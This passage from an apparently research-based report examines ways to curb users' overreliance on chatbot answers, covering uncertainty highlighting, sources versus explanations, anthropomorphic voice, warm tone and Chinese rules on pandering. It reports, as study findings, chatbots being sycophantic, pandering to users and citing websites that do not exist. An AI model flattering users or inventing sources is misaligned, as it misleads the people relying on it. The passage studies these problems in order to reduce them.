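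Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer is more precise, but has had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested this and other methods with 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. Warren and colleagues report that the highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. The second effect could not have appeared in a study that used only wrong answers.

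### Sources and checks on particular claims

A user who reads that coughing stops heart attacks would benefit most from learning that nothing supports the claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined how 308 people used a chatbot's answers when it added explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the study, people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot, but still accepted some wrong answers.

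These findings distinguish explanations from sources, which look alike on the screen. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it can sound convincing without adding independent evidence, while a source lets the user compare the answer with something the model did not write.

Citing sources helps only if the sources are real and people read them. Warren and colleagues interviewed one person who had followed a chatbot's links to websites that did not exist, and another who said they would probably not check a source if they were in a rush. The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Nearly 95 per cent said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

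A real source can also fail to support the claim beside it. For example, a chatbot could recommend coughing through a heart attack and link to a hospital page about coached coughing. A user who saw only the link might take it as proof. An excerpt would be more useful if it showed that hospital staff use the technique on monitored patients during a sudden abnormal heart rhythm. The interviewees said they wanted the exact passage that a chatbot had relied on. Excerpts would also take less effort to check than links, which could matter more than changing how prominent the links are.

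Corrections after the event are a further option, but Sen and Lee's experiment with a friendly chatbot tested only accurate ones.

### Plainer wording

A company worried about the effect of tone could make its chatbot sound less human. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Their 2,165 American participants used a simulated language model that either only wrote its answers or also spoke them aloud, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated the information as more accurate when they could hear a voice. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk in only one of the contexts tested. Removing the voice therefore seems to have more effect than removing the pronoun, which seems to do little. The ratings do not show whether either change would help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

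In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, an enthusiastic style raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Plainer wording would therefore probably lower acceptance of both, making users more cautious but no better at telling true answers from false ones.

Plainer wording may still help by making a chatbot's answers more accurate. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold rewrites made fewer errors than the warm ones, so training a chatbot to use a plainer style might also reduce its errors. That benefit would easily pass the test, since users would see fewer false claims without having to reject any true ones. But Pulipaka and colleagues reduced sycophancy with a prompt that also asked the model to acknowledge feelings, so a company may be able to get much of the benefit without making its chatbot cold.

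Of the three sets of rules, only the Chinese measures address this kind of behaviour directly. Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It is meant to protect relationships rather than accuracy, but a chatbot that pandered less would probably also agree with fewer of its users' mistakes.

A notice could instead tell users that a chatbot's sympathy is no evidence for its claims. Researchers could test this by giving people the same right and wrong answers in warm and neutral wording, and showing the notice with half of each. The notice would work if it stopped warmth from increasing agreement with wrong answers while agreement with right answers stayed high. It may well fail, because users who disregard the sympathy still have to check elsewhere whether the claim is true.
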